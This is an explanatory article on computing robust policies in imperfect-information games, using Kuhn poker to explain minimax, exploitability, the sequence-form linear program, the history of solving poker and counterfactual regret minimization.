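# What Large-Scale Game Solving Shows About Computing Robust Agents

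## What makes a policy robust in a game with hidden information?

Game solving is the computation of policies that hold up against any opponent in a given game. A policy, which game theorists call a "strategy", is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation a player can face. Poker has been the main test case because players act without seeing each other's cards, and the search methods used in strong chess programs do not work in that setting without changes. In 2015 researchers solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), it was the largest game of hidden information played by people that had been solved by then.

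Outside card games too, anyone who has to commit to a defence before knowing the attack would like a guarantee that does not depend on predicting it. One example is the developer of a language model that strangers will try to trick into producing harmful output.

### A three-card poker game

Real poker is far too big to write out on a page. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn cut it down to three cards and one bet. This version is small enough to solve by hand, but good play still involves bluffing.

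The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and draws one card, which only that player sees. The third card stays face down. Player 1 may check, which adds no money, or bet one more chip. A player who faces a bet may fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. The betting can take five courses:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
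|---|---|---|---|
| check | check | | higher card wins 1 |
| check | bet | fold | player 2 wins 1 |
| check | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

The results are net winnings, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Games with this property are zero-sum.

A game tree is a diagram of everything that can happen in a game. This one starts with a chance move, the deal, which has six equally likely outcomes. The players' choices follow each deal, with one branch per action, and every path ends in a payoff. Each deal can be followed by five different betting sequences, so there are thirty possible plays.

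The tree alone does not show what the players know. If player 1 holds the queen, they cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so they have to act the same way in both cases. In *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, Koller and Pfeffer describe the standard remedy of grouping the positions a player cannot tell apart into an information set and requiring one decision for the whole group. In Kuhn poker, the 24 positions where a player must act form 12 information sets of two positions each. Each player has six information sets, one for each of the three cards in each of two betting situations.

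A full policy for one player is therefore a list of six probabilities. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* calls a policy that randomizes at each information set a "behavior strategy". A player could instead draw one complete plan at random before the game starts. The two approaches are equivalent as long as players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they saw or did.

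Once both players have policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, each play $z$ has a probability $P(z)$, found by multiplying the probabilities along its path. Player $i$'s expected payoff is the average over all plays:

$$u_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sum_z P(z)\,u_i(z)$$

### Why predictable play loses

Chess has an optimal policy that never randomizes. When a game has hidden information, optimal play may require randomizing, and rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. It counts as a game of hidden information because one can draw it as a tree in which one player moves first and the other replies without seeing the move.

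In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, a player who always makes the same throw loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. If the player instead makes each throw with probability one third, every reply earns the opponent 0 on average. An opponent can gain only a little from a small bias. Against a player who throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, always throwing paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per round.

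Koller and Pfeffer point out that a program's policy is especially easy for an opponent to discover. The code is sometimes accessible, and a program that always plays the same way reveals its policy to anyone who tests it intensively. If the policy is an optimal randomized one, the opponent can know every probability in it and still gain nothing, provided the individual random draws stay secret.

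Bluffing in Kuhn poker works on the same principle. Suppose player 1 holds the queen, checks, and faces a bet. Player 2 always bets the king here, and bluffs with the jack one time in three. The bet then comes from a king with probability 3/4 and from a jack with probability 1/4. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling yields

$$\tfrac34(-2)+\tfrac14(+2)=-1$$

which is the same, so player 1 has no good answer to find. If player 2 bluffs less often, folding becomes the better reply; if more often, calling does.

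### Best response, maximin and equilibrium

That calculation is one step of a best response, the policy that does best against one fixed, known opponent policy:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_2)=\arg\max_{\pi_1'}\,u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)$$

If the opponent's policy is fixed, their moves can be treated as chance moves, which leaves only one decision-maker. Schmid shows that a best response can then be computed in a pass through the tree. Working backwards from the end of the game, the algorithm chooses the best action at each information set, based on how likely each position in the set is given the opponent's policy. This best response doesn't need to randomize.

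Extending the computation to all of player 1's cards shows how much player 1 can gain when player 2 bluffs too often or too rarely. Suppose player 2 plays correctly except in how often they bluff with the jack. A best-responding player 1 wins 1/18 of a chip per hand if player 2 never bluffs and 1/6 if player 2 always bluffs, but loses 1/18 if player 2 bluffs one time in three.

A cautious player might therefore choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. This is the maximin policy, the one with the highest guaranteed expected payoff against any opponent:

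$$\pi_1^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

It looks like a pessimist's rule, since it treats the opponent as someone who already knows the policy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in two-player zero-sum games the pessimism costs nothing. This is the minimax theorem:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=v$$

On the left, player 1 commits to a policy and player 2 replies to it; in the middle, the order is reversed. Both expressions equal $v$, the value of the game to player 1. This equality depends on letting the players randomize. If rock-paper-scissors players had to commit to a single throw, the left side would be −1 and the middle +1.

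A Nash equilibrium, named after John Nash (*Non-Cooperative Games*, 1951), is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Schmid proves that in two-player zero-sum games, a pair of policies is an equilibrium exactly when both are maximin policies. *Student of Games* (2021) adds that equilibria in these games are interchangeable, so a player can use their half of any equilibrium without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. Neither property holds in general when there are more than two players or when players' interests partly overlap.

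Kuhn worked out every equilibrium of the three-card game. Player 2 has only one optimal policy:

- With the king, bet or call.
- With the queen, check when possible and call a bet one time in three.
- With the jack, fold to a bet, and after a check bluff one time in three.

Player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies, one for each probability $g$ of opening with a bet on the king. In each, player 1 bets the jack with probability $g/3$ and always checks the queen. If player 2 bets after a check, player 1 always calls with the king, calls with the queen with probability $(g+1)/3$, and always folds the jack. The game's value to player 1 is −1/18, so player 1 loses on average one chip every eighteen hands even with perfect play. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first.

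### What low exploitability promises

Solvers for larger games usually stop at policies that are close to an equilibrium, and "close" needs a measure. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains beyond the value of the game, averaged over the seats. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a formula equivalent to the one below, in which $b_1$ is the expected payoff of a best-responding player 1 against $\pi_2$, and $b_2$ that of a best-responding player 2 against $\pi_1$:

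$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}$$

The values of the two seats cancel in the sum, so $v$ does not appear. If someone plays perfectly as player 1 but never bluffs as player 2, a best responder earns 1/18 against the first policy (the normal profit of the second seat) and the same against the second, so the exploitability is 1/18 of a chip per hand. When exploitability is zero, the pair of policies is an equilibrium.

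The promise is a floor. Write $e(\pi_i)$ for what a best responder gains against player $i$'s policy in that one seat, and $v_i$ for that seat's value. Then, as Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, put it in slightly different notation, for every opponent policy $\pi_{-i}$

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\;\ge\;v_i-e(\pi_i)$$

The one-line proof is that, in a zero-sum game, the most an opponent can win is the most the player can lose. It does not require a model of the opponent. Li and Huang's version even covers an adversary who knows the policy and picks a new reply before every hand.

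A good record against a fixed set of opponents does not show that a policy is robust. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for measuring exploitability, since tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit particular flaws but have large flaws of their own. Rudolph and colleagues also observe that in complex games, agents with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably in practice.

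The floor is a poor guide to how much a policy wins from weak players. The earlier player 2 who never bluffs loses nothing by this mistake against any of Kuhn's optimal policies for player 1. Player 1 still loses 1/18 per hand, while a best response would win 1/18. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives a starker example, in which an opponent has thrown rock a thousand times in a row and equilibrium play still throws paper only a third of the time.

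Equilibrium play can forgo large winnings against flawed opponents. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) tested an agent that adapts to its opponent in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Against a wildly aggressive opponent, the adaptive agent won 0.839 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a standard unit of bet size), while equilibrium play won 0.018. But the adaptive agent did worse than equilibrium play against four of the twelve flawed opponents and against the equilibrium policy itself. Li and Huang measured the risk of exploiting an opponent as much as possible. Against 24 flawed Leduc opponents, exact best responses earned on average 1.17 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, but the most exploitable of those responses would lose 6.11 chips per hand to an opponent who fully exploited it, roughly the maximum the game allows.

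The floor is also an average, so a single hand can fall below it. In Kuhn poker, a perfect player 2 sometimes calls with the queen and loses two chips to the king. Such losses average out over many hands. But where a single loss would be ruinous, a bound on expected payoff protects less than it seems to, unless the payoffs reflect how bad that loss is.

The guaranteed minimum holds only for one game, with its particular moves, information and payoffs. Kuhn's own variations show how sensitive it can be to the size of the bet. When the bet is twice the ante, player 2 can play optimally by betting and calling only with the king, and the value of the game is 0. In the original game, where the bet equals the ante, a best-responding player 1 wins 1/6 of a chip per hand against that same policy. An opponent who could peek at the cards would also be playing a different game, so the guarantee would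 not apply.

Exploitability also does not rank agents by general skill. In Schmid's example, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

### Regret over repeated play

Exploitability describes a policy that stays put. For a player whose policy changes from round to round, the usual yardstick is regret: how much better the best fixed policy in hindsight would have done than the policies actually played. Over $T$ rounds,

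$$R_i^T=\max_{\pi_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^t)-u_i(\pi_i^t,\pi_{-i}^t)\Big]$$

Someone who throws rock ten times against ten papers loses 10 points. Ten scissors would have won 10, so the regret is 20. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Randomizing is necessary here too, because an adversary who can predict the learner's choice can punish it every time. Counterfactual regret minimization relies on the fact that when both players of a zero-sum game keep their average regret low, their average policies approach an equilibrium.

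Minimax regret can choose a different policy from maximin. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, minimax regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for each possible world, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the payoffs for success and failure are far enough apart, minimax regret selects such a policy but maximin may not.

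## How does the sequence form make a game tree solvable?

Kuhn solved his three-card game by hand. One way to solve a larger game is to turn it into a table. Each row is a complete plan for player 1, with an action for every situation that could come up. Each column is such a plan for player 2, and each cell holds the expected payoff when the two plans are played against each other. Linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities, can then find a maximin policy. Von Stengel's *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (1999) traces the connection between linear programming and zero-sum games to von Neumann and George Dantzig in the late 1940s.

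The table quickly becomes too large as games grow. With each card in Kuhn poker, player 1 can bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call. Three options for each of three cards make 3³ = 27 plans. Player 2 needs a response to a check and a response to a bet, which makes four options per card and 4³ = 64 plans. Farina's lecture *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (2023) gives these counts, which make a table of 1,728 cells. A computer handles that easily, but every further information set multiplies the number of plans. Leduc hold'em, the six-card game from the previous section, has only 288 information sets, yet *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports more than 10⁸⁶ complete plans for it.

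An ordinary Kuhn poker policy is much shorter to describe, with only six probabilities, but the expected payoff is not linear in them. If player 1 checks with the queen and later calls a bet, the probability of that play includes the chance of checking multiplied by the chance of calling. A linear program cannot contain this product because both chances are unknowns.

### Sequences instead of plans

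The sequence form avoids this by replacing each such product with a single variable. A sequence is the list of moves one player has made on the way to some point in the game, including the information sets where the player made them. Player 1 has four sequences with the queen: check (Qc), bet (Qb), check then fold (Qcf), and check then call (Qcc). The other two cards add four each, so player 1 has 12 sequences, as does player 2.

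The realization probability of a sequence, written $x_\sigma$ for player 1, is the product of that player's own action probabilities along it. It leaves out the deal and the opponent's moves. Someone who checks the queen 80% of the time, and then calls half the bets that follow, has $x_{Qc}=0.8$ and $x_{Qcc}=0.4$. The whole list of these numbers is a realization plan. For the queen, it must satisfy

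$$x_{Qc}+x_{Qb}=1,\qquad x_{Qcf}+x_{Qcc}=x_{Qc},\qquad x\ge 0$$

The probability flowing into a decision must equal the total flowing out through the available actions. The jack and the king have matching equations, so player 1 has six in all. Von Stengel proves that every policy produces numbers that satisfy these constraints, and that any numbers that satisfy them come from some policy.

To play from a realization plan, a player finds the probability of each action by dividing the weight of the sequence ending in that action by the weight of the sequence leading up to it. In the example, the probability of calling with the queen is $x_{Qcc}/x_{Qc}$ = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If $x_{Qc}$ is zero, a player following the plan never reaches that decision, so any choice there is consistent with the plan.

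No player has more sequences than the tree has nodes, so the description grows only linearly with the tree. The payoff also becomes simple. Each play $z$ ends with one sequence for player 1, $\sigma(z)$, and one for player 2, $\tau(z)$. If $p_0(z)$ is the probability of the chance moves and $y$ is player 2's realization plan, then

$$u_1(x,y)=\sum_z p_0(z)\,u_1(z)\,x_{\sigma(z)}\,y_{\tau(z)}=x^{\top}Ay$$

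For example, suppose player 1 has the queen and player 2 the jack, which happens with probability 1/6. If player 1 checks, player 2 bets, and player 1 calls, then player 1 wins 2. This play adds $\tfrac16\cdot 2\cdot x_{Qcc}\,y_{Jb}$ to the sum. The matrix $A$ has just 30 non-zero entries, one for each possible play. The payoff is bilinear: it is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed and linear in $y$ when $x$ is fixed.

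### The linear program for Kuhn poker

Player 1 wants the $x$ that maximizes the minimum of $x^{\top}Ay$ over all of player 2's plans. One problem is nested inside another, and a linear program has room for only one objective. Duality removes the inner problem. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and if both have feasible solutions their optimal values are equal. When $x$ is fixed, player 2's best response is itself a linear program. Write its flow constraints as $Fy=f$. Then

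$$\min_{y\ge0,\;Fy=f}\;(A^{\top}x)^{\top}y\;=\;\max_{w:\;F^{\top}w\le A^{\top}x}\;f^{\top}w$$

Both sides now maximize, so player 1 can choose $x$ and $w$ together. With $Ex=e$ for player 1's own flow constraints, the full program is

$$\max_{x,\,w}\; f^{\top}w\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ex=e,\quad F^{\top}w\le A^{\top}x,\quad x\ge0$$

Kuhn poker shows why this works without using the theorem. Each of player 2's information sets has its own $w$. At each set, player 2 picks the action that is worse for player 1, so the set contributes the smaller of two numbers to player 1's payoff. That number is the largest $w$ that exceeds neither of the two, so maximizing $w$ subject to two inequalities gives the minimum.

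If player 2 holds the jack and player 1 has checked, the two rows are

$$w_{J}^{\text{check}}\le\tfrac16\,(x_{Qc}+x_{Kc})$$

$$w_{J}^{\text{check}}\le\tfrac16\,(-x_{Qcf}+2x_{Qcc}-x_{Kcf}+2x_{Kcc})$$

The upper row is for checking behind, which loses 1 to either higher card. The lower row is for bluffing, which wins 1 whenever player 1 folds and loses 2 whenever player 1 calls. If player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, the rows for folding and calling are

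$$w_{Q}^{\text{bet}}\le\tfrac16\,(x_{Jb}+x_{Kb}),\qquad w_{Q}^{\text{bet}}\le\tfrac16\,(-2x_{Jb}+2x_{Kb})$$

The complete program has 18 variables, six equations and twelve rows of this kind. Player 2 moves at most once per hand, so the objective is the sum of the six $w$'s. In games with more moves, the row for a sequence also contains the $w$'s of the decisions that directly follow it. The constraints then pass values up the tree, much as the best-response calculation in the previous section does.

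In one optimal solution, player 1 always bets the king, bets the jack one time in three and always checks the queen, then calls with it two times in three. Substituting these numbers into the twelve rows gives the following limits, in eighteenths of a chip:

| Player 2's card | Player 1's move | Limit if player 2 checks or folds | Limit if player 2 bets or calls | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | check | 3 | 3 | 3 |
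| Jack | bet | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Queen | check | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Queen | bet | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| King | check | −5 | −7 | −7 |
| King | bet | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The last column adds up to −1, which makes the value −1/18 of a chip per hand, as Kuhn found. That value depends partly on player 1 bluffing with the jack, the lowest card. If player 1 stops betting the jack and changes nothing else, the value falls to −1/9, because a bet would then always mean a king and player 2 could fold every time without giving up a winning hand.

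Kuhn's other equilibria for player 1 are equally good solutions of the program, and which of them comes out depends on the solver.

A standard solver also returns the dual solution, which assigns a weight to each of the twelve rows. These weights are player 2's realization plan. The two jack rows above, for example, get 2/3 for checking and 1/3 for bluffing. A row can have a positive weight only if it holds with equality, so calling with the jack gets zero. Together, the two plans prove that the answer is right, because player 1's plan guarantees at least −1/18 and player 2's plan keeps player 1 from getting more.

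### Decisions the optimal plan never reaches

The division rule left open the case of a decision reached with probability zero, where the linear program does not favor any action over another. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, illustrate this with a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a 52-card deck. Player 1 may end the game at once, with no money changing hands, or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 should never make the offer, so in equilibrium player 2 never has to guess. When they solved the game with the sequence-form program in Gambit, a game theory software package, player 2's policy was to guess that the card is the ace, which is wrong 51 times in 52.

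The policy is still maximin, with an exploitability of zero, but it forgoes most of the available gain when an opponent makes a mistake. Similarly, in a version of Kuhn poker that allows one raise, the computed strategy for player 1 sometimes only called a bet when holding the best card, because a sensible opponent would never have called a raise.

The remedy in Miltersen and Sørensen is to force both players to reach every information set with some tiny probability, then let that probability shrink to zero. The resulting policies remain maximin and also respond sensibly to mistakes the opponent has already made. Finding them still takes only polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the game description. This seems worth doing for any computed policy that will be deployed, since real opponents leave the equilibrium path and exploitability does not measure how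 well the policy plays there.

### Why the players must remember

The flow constraints depend on perfect recall. All positions in an information set must follow the same sequence of the player's own moves and information sets, because that sequence supplies the right-hand side of that set's constraint.

Suppose that player 1 in Kuhn poker forgot their card after checking. The three decisions about calling a bet would merge into one, and player 1 would have to call with the same probability whatever the card. For the jack and the queen this means

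$$\frac{x_{Jcc}}{x_{Jc}}=\frac{x_{Qcc}}{x_{Qc}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_{Jcc}\,x_{Qc}=x_{Qcc}\,x_{Jc}$$

With imperfect recall, the problem again contains products of unknowns, so it is no longer a linear program. A cleverer description than the sequence form would not remove this difficulty. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time.

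### From Romanovskii to Texas hold'em

I. V. Romanovskii published the essential result in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades, as von Stengel recounts. Reinhard Selten described policies by sequences in 1988 because of their linearity, but not for computation. In 1992, Koller and Megiddo gave a polynomial-time algorithm for games with perfect recall. It used sequences for one player and complete plans for the other, so the linear program could have exponentially many inequalities, which the algorithm checked only as needed. Von Stengel used sequences for both players, and with Koller and Megiddo he presented the compact linear program in 1994. In 1996 the three extended the approach to games that are not zero-sum, where the equilibrium conditions do not reduce to a linear program.

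Koller and Pfeffer used the sequence form in 1997 to solve poker games with up to 140,000 nodes. Bowling and colleagues quote their view that the field was "nowhere close to being able to solve huge games such as full-scale poker".

Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ positions. In 2003, Billings, Burch and colleagues at the University of Alberta replaced it with several models of about 10⁷ positions each in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*. They sorted the possible hands into six or seven groups per player and solved the models as linear programs. The resulting poker programs were the first that strong human players did not completely outclass. Gautam Rao, then one of the best players in the world, finished ahead after about 7,000 hands, but the margin was too small to be statistically conclusive. Because the linear programs described only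 the models, the policies came with no bound on their exploitability in real hold'em.

In 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm exactly solved a larger game, Rhode Island hold'em, which researchers had invented as a test case. Each player has one private card, and the dealer turns over two shared cards, with a round of betting at each stage. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Gilpin and Sandholm first merged strategically identical situations, which kept the solution exact and left 3.94 million information sets. They then solved the reduced game with linear programming.

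### Why memory ran out

Even when the problem grows only linearly with the size of the tree, an enormous tree makes it hard to solve. The Alberta programs took up to two gigabytes of memory and usually less than a day to solve, and larger ones would not fit in memory. Billings and colleagues thought that more refined techniques might allow one or two more groups of hands per player. The gain would be so small because, with three betting rounds and two players, the number of combinations grows roughly with the sixth power of the number of groups, so going from seven to eight more than doubles it.

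The payoff matrix takes up most of the memory. Each player in Texas hold'em can have any of 1,326 private hands, and almost any of them can face almost any of the opponent's. *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) reports 95,220 sequences but 58.7 million non-zero payoffs for one late-stage poker position. Ordinary linear programming solvers need all of these payoffs written out, and their time per step often grows faster than the number of payoffs. Counterfactual regret minimization, which overtook linear programming from 2007 on, can compute payoffs from the game's rules as needed. It stores only a few numbers per action, so its memory use grows linearly with the number of information sets, while that of efficient linear programming grows quadratically.

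Zhang and Sandholm found a way to remove much of this difference. When the players show their cards, the payoff depends only on which hand is stronger, so to evaluate one of player 2's hands, a solver needs the total weight of the weaker hands player 1 might hold and the total weight of the stronger ones. Many of player 2's hands share large parts of these sums. Their algorithm finds these shared parts automatically and gives each its own variable, which reduces the number of entries per hand from around a thousand to around ten.

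They tested this on late positions from matches played by the poker program Libratus. In the position with 58.7 million payoffs, 740,000 entries were enough to represent them. Memory use fell from 5.6 gigabytes to 259 megabytes, and total time, including compression, fell from 48 minutes to about eight and a half. When a fast variant of counterfactual regret minimization ran for the same time, the two players could still gain a combined 0.0002 big blinds per hand by switching to their best responses, compared with less than a ten-millionth of a big blind for the linear program's solution.

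This comparison probably makes linear programming look better than it is. The rival code was built for positions one betting round earlier, and Zhang and Sandholm estimate that it used about 20 times as much time and memory as necessary on the final round. In the one earlier-round position they tried, the rival code was more accurate than the fastest linear programming method in the same time and used less than a tenth of the memory. 0.0002 big blinds is also already far too small to matter at a poker table. Linear programming's advantage is that its answers are nearly exact, so they can be used to check approximate methods. It can also be very fast on small games. A commercial solver took 0.08 seconds to solve a nine-card version of Leduc hold'em, while a general-purpose regret-minimization program needed 15 minutes to come close.

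The sequence form remains useful for games too large for linear programming. Farina presents linear programming and counterfactual regret minimization as two ways of solving the same problem, which is to find the realization plan that maximizes one player's minimum expected payoff over the other player's realization plans.

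## How does counterfactual regret minimization work?

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) has two policies play each other repeatedly, whereas linear programming finds a maximin policy by solving one large system of constraints. After each round, CFR shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better, and at the end it outputs each player's average policy. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) proved that these averages approach an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall.

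### Regret matching at one decision

At each information set, CFR uses a rule called regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. The player keeps a running total of regret for every action, meaning how much more that action would have earned so far than the player's actual play did. In the next round, each action gets a probability proportional to its total, with negative totals counted as zero:

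$$\pi^{t+1}(a)=\frac{R^{+}(a)}{\sum_b R^{+}(b)},\qquad R^{+}(a)=\max(R(a),0)$$

If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates the rule with rock-paper-scissors. A player throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2, and the next policy is (0, 1/3, 2/3). If the player then draws scissors from this policy and the opponent throws rock, the round adds regrets of 1, 2 and 0, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2 and the policy to (1/6, 1/2, 1/3).

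With $|A|$ actions whose payoffs differ by at most $\Delta$, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$. To see why, consider the sum of the squares of the positive totals. Multiply each action's regret in the new round by its old positive total and add up the products:

$$\sum_a R^{+}(a)\Big[u(a)-\sum_b\pi(b)\,u(b)\Big]=0$$

The result is zero because the probabilities $\pi(b)$ are proportional to $R^{+}(b)$. The cross term therefore vanishes when we expand the squares, and the sum of squares grows by at most $|A|\Delta^2$ per round. After $T$ rounds the sum is at most $|A|\Delta^2T$, so no single regret can exceed $\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$.

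The argument does not depend on where the payoffs come from, so the bound holds even if the opponent sees each policy before replying to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.035 points per round.

Other rules have similar guarantees. Schmid describes one called Hedge, whose bound grows more slowly with the number of actions. Unlike regret matching, though, Hedge has a parameter to set.

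### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose both players of a zero-sum game use rules like this, and after $T$ rounds the average regret of each is at most $e$. Write $x_t$ and $y_t$ for their realization plans in round $t$, so that player 1's expected payoff is $x_t^{\top}Ay_t$. The two regret conditions are

$$\max_x\frac1T\sum_t x^{\top}Ay_t-\frac1T\sum_t x_t^{\top}Ay_t\le e$$

$$\frac1T\sum_t x_t^{\top}Ay_t-\min_y\frac1T\sum_t x_t^{\top}Ay\le e$$

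Adding them cancels the payoffs that the players actually earned. Since the payoff is linear in each plan, averaging over the opponent's plans is the same as playing against the opponent's average plan. This leaves

$$\max_x x^{\top}A\bar y-\min_y\bar x^{\top}Ay\le 2e$$

The payoff when both players use their average policies, $\bar x^{\top}A\bar y$, lies between these two terms, so neither player can gain more than $2e$ by deviating. The average policies are therefore a $2e$-equilibrium. Exploitability is half of the left side, so it is at most $e$.

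The averaging has to be done on realization plans, which means weighting each round's action probabilities by how likely the player was to reach the decision through their own moves:

$$\bar\pi_i(a\mid I)=\frac{\sum_t P_i^t(I)\,\pi_i^t(a\mid I)}{\sum_t P_i^t(I)}$$

Here $P_i^t(I)$ is the realization probability of player $i$'s moves up to information set $I$. Suppose that in one round of Kuhn poker player 1 always checks the queen and always calls a bet, and in the next round checks it a quarter of the time and never calls. Weighting the rounds equally would give a calling probability of 0.5. The correct average weights each round by the probability that player 1 checks, which gives 1/1.25 = 0.8.

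The cancellation also requires both regrets to refer to the same pairs of policies. Some implementations update the players in turn, so player 2 responds to a policy player 1 has just adopted. The earned payoffs in the two conditions then differ and no longer cancel. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) cites a sequence of such updates that leaves both players with zero regret but high exploitability. It also proves that CFR itself is safe with alternating updates, because each update improves the policy and this improvement makes up for the missing cancellation.

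### Splitting regret across information sets

CFR keeps a small table of regrets at each information set, because even small poker games have far too many complete plans for regret matching to treat each plan as one action. This works only if the regrets in the tables add up to an upper bound on the regret of the whole policy.

They do if each is measured in counterfactual value. The counterfactual value of action $a$ at information set $I$ is

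$$v_i^t(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}P_{-i}^t(h)\sum_z P^t(z\mid h,a)\,u_i(z)$$

The inner sum is player $i$'s expected payoff from position $h$ after taking action $a$, if both players then follow their current policies. The weight $P_{-i}^t(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves leading to $h$. The value is called "counterfactual" because this weight leaves out player $i$'s own probabilities, as though player $i$ had played to reach $I$.

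The counterfactual regret for an action compares its value with that of the current policy at the same information set:

$$r_i^t(I,a)=v_i^t(I,a)-\sum_b\pi_i^t(b\mid I)\,v_i^t(I,b)$$

CFR adds these up over the rounds and applies regret matching to the totals. Let $R_i^T(I)$ be the largest total at $I$ after $T$ rounds. The decomposition theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues bounds the regret of the whole policy:

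$$R_i^T\le\sum_{I}\max\big(R_i^T(I),\,0\big)$$

Kuhn poker is small enough to show why. Suppose player 1 holds the queen and switches from the policies actually played to a plan of checking and then calling any bet. The gain from switching has two parts. The first is the gain from always checking while still responding to bets as before, which is the counterfactual regret for checking at the first decision. The second is the further gain from always calling, which is the counterfactual regret for calling at the second decision. Neither part can exceed the largest positive regret at its decision. The same is true for the other plans and the other cards. Since player 1 can choose the best plan for each card separately, player 1's total regret is at most the sum of these largest positive regrets over all six information sets.

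Zinkevich and colleagues prove the result for larger trees by repeating this step from the last decisions back to the first. Perfect recall ensures that no information set can follow two different actions at the same decision, so none is counted twice.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the whole policy's regret, so if regret per round shrinks to zero at every information set, it also shrinks to zero for the whole policy. The average policies then approach an equilibrium.

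### The first iterations in Kuhn poker

One iteration of CFR has three steps:

1. Set the policy at every information set by regret matching.
2. Go through the game tree, multiplying probabilities on the way down and passing expected payoffs back up.
3. Add the new counterfactual regrets to the totals, and add the current policy, weighted by the player's own probability of getting there, to a second set of totals for the average.

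At the start there are no regrets, so every action in Kuhn poker has probability one half. Suppose player 1 holds the king, the best card. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds half the time, for a gain of 1, and calls half the time, for a gain of 2, so betting earns 1.5 on average. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks half the time, for a gain of 1, and bets half the time. Player 1 then folds or calls that bet with equal probability, which earns 0.5 on average, so checking earns 0.75 on average.

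The current policy mixes the two equally and earns 1.125 on average, so betting is better by 0.375 and checking is worse by the same amount. Player 1 gets the king one time in three, so we multiply these differences by 1/3 to get counterfactual regrets of +0.125 for betting and −0.125 for checking. Only betting has positive total regret, so the next policy always bets with the king.

With the jack, a bet wins 1 if player 2 folds and loses 2 if player 2 calls, for an average of −0.5. Checking loses 1 if player 2 also checks. If player 2 bets instead, player 1 loses 1 by folding or 2 by calling, so checking averages −1.25. The differences are the same as for the king, as they are for the queen:

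| Player 1's card | Bet | Check | Current policy | Regret for betting | Regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Queen | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Jack | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.875 | +0.125 | −0.125 |

So player 1 bets every hand in the second iteration. This is far from equilibrium, where player 1 never bets the queen and bets the jack at most a third of the time. Betting looks good because a uniformly random player 2 folds the king half the time.

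The first iteration also updates the decisions that come after a check. If player 1 checks with the king and player 2 bets, calling wins 2 and folding loses 1, and the current policy averages 0.5. Calling beats that average by 1.5. The algorithm multiplies this difference by 1/6, which is the 1/3 chance of the deal times the 1/2 chance that player 2 bets. It leaves out player 1's probability of checking. The regret for calling is 1.5/6 = +0.25, and from now on player 1 calls with the king.

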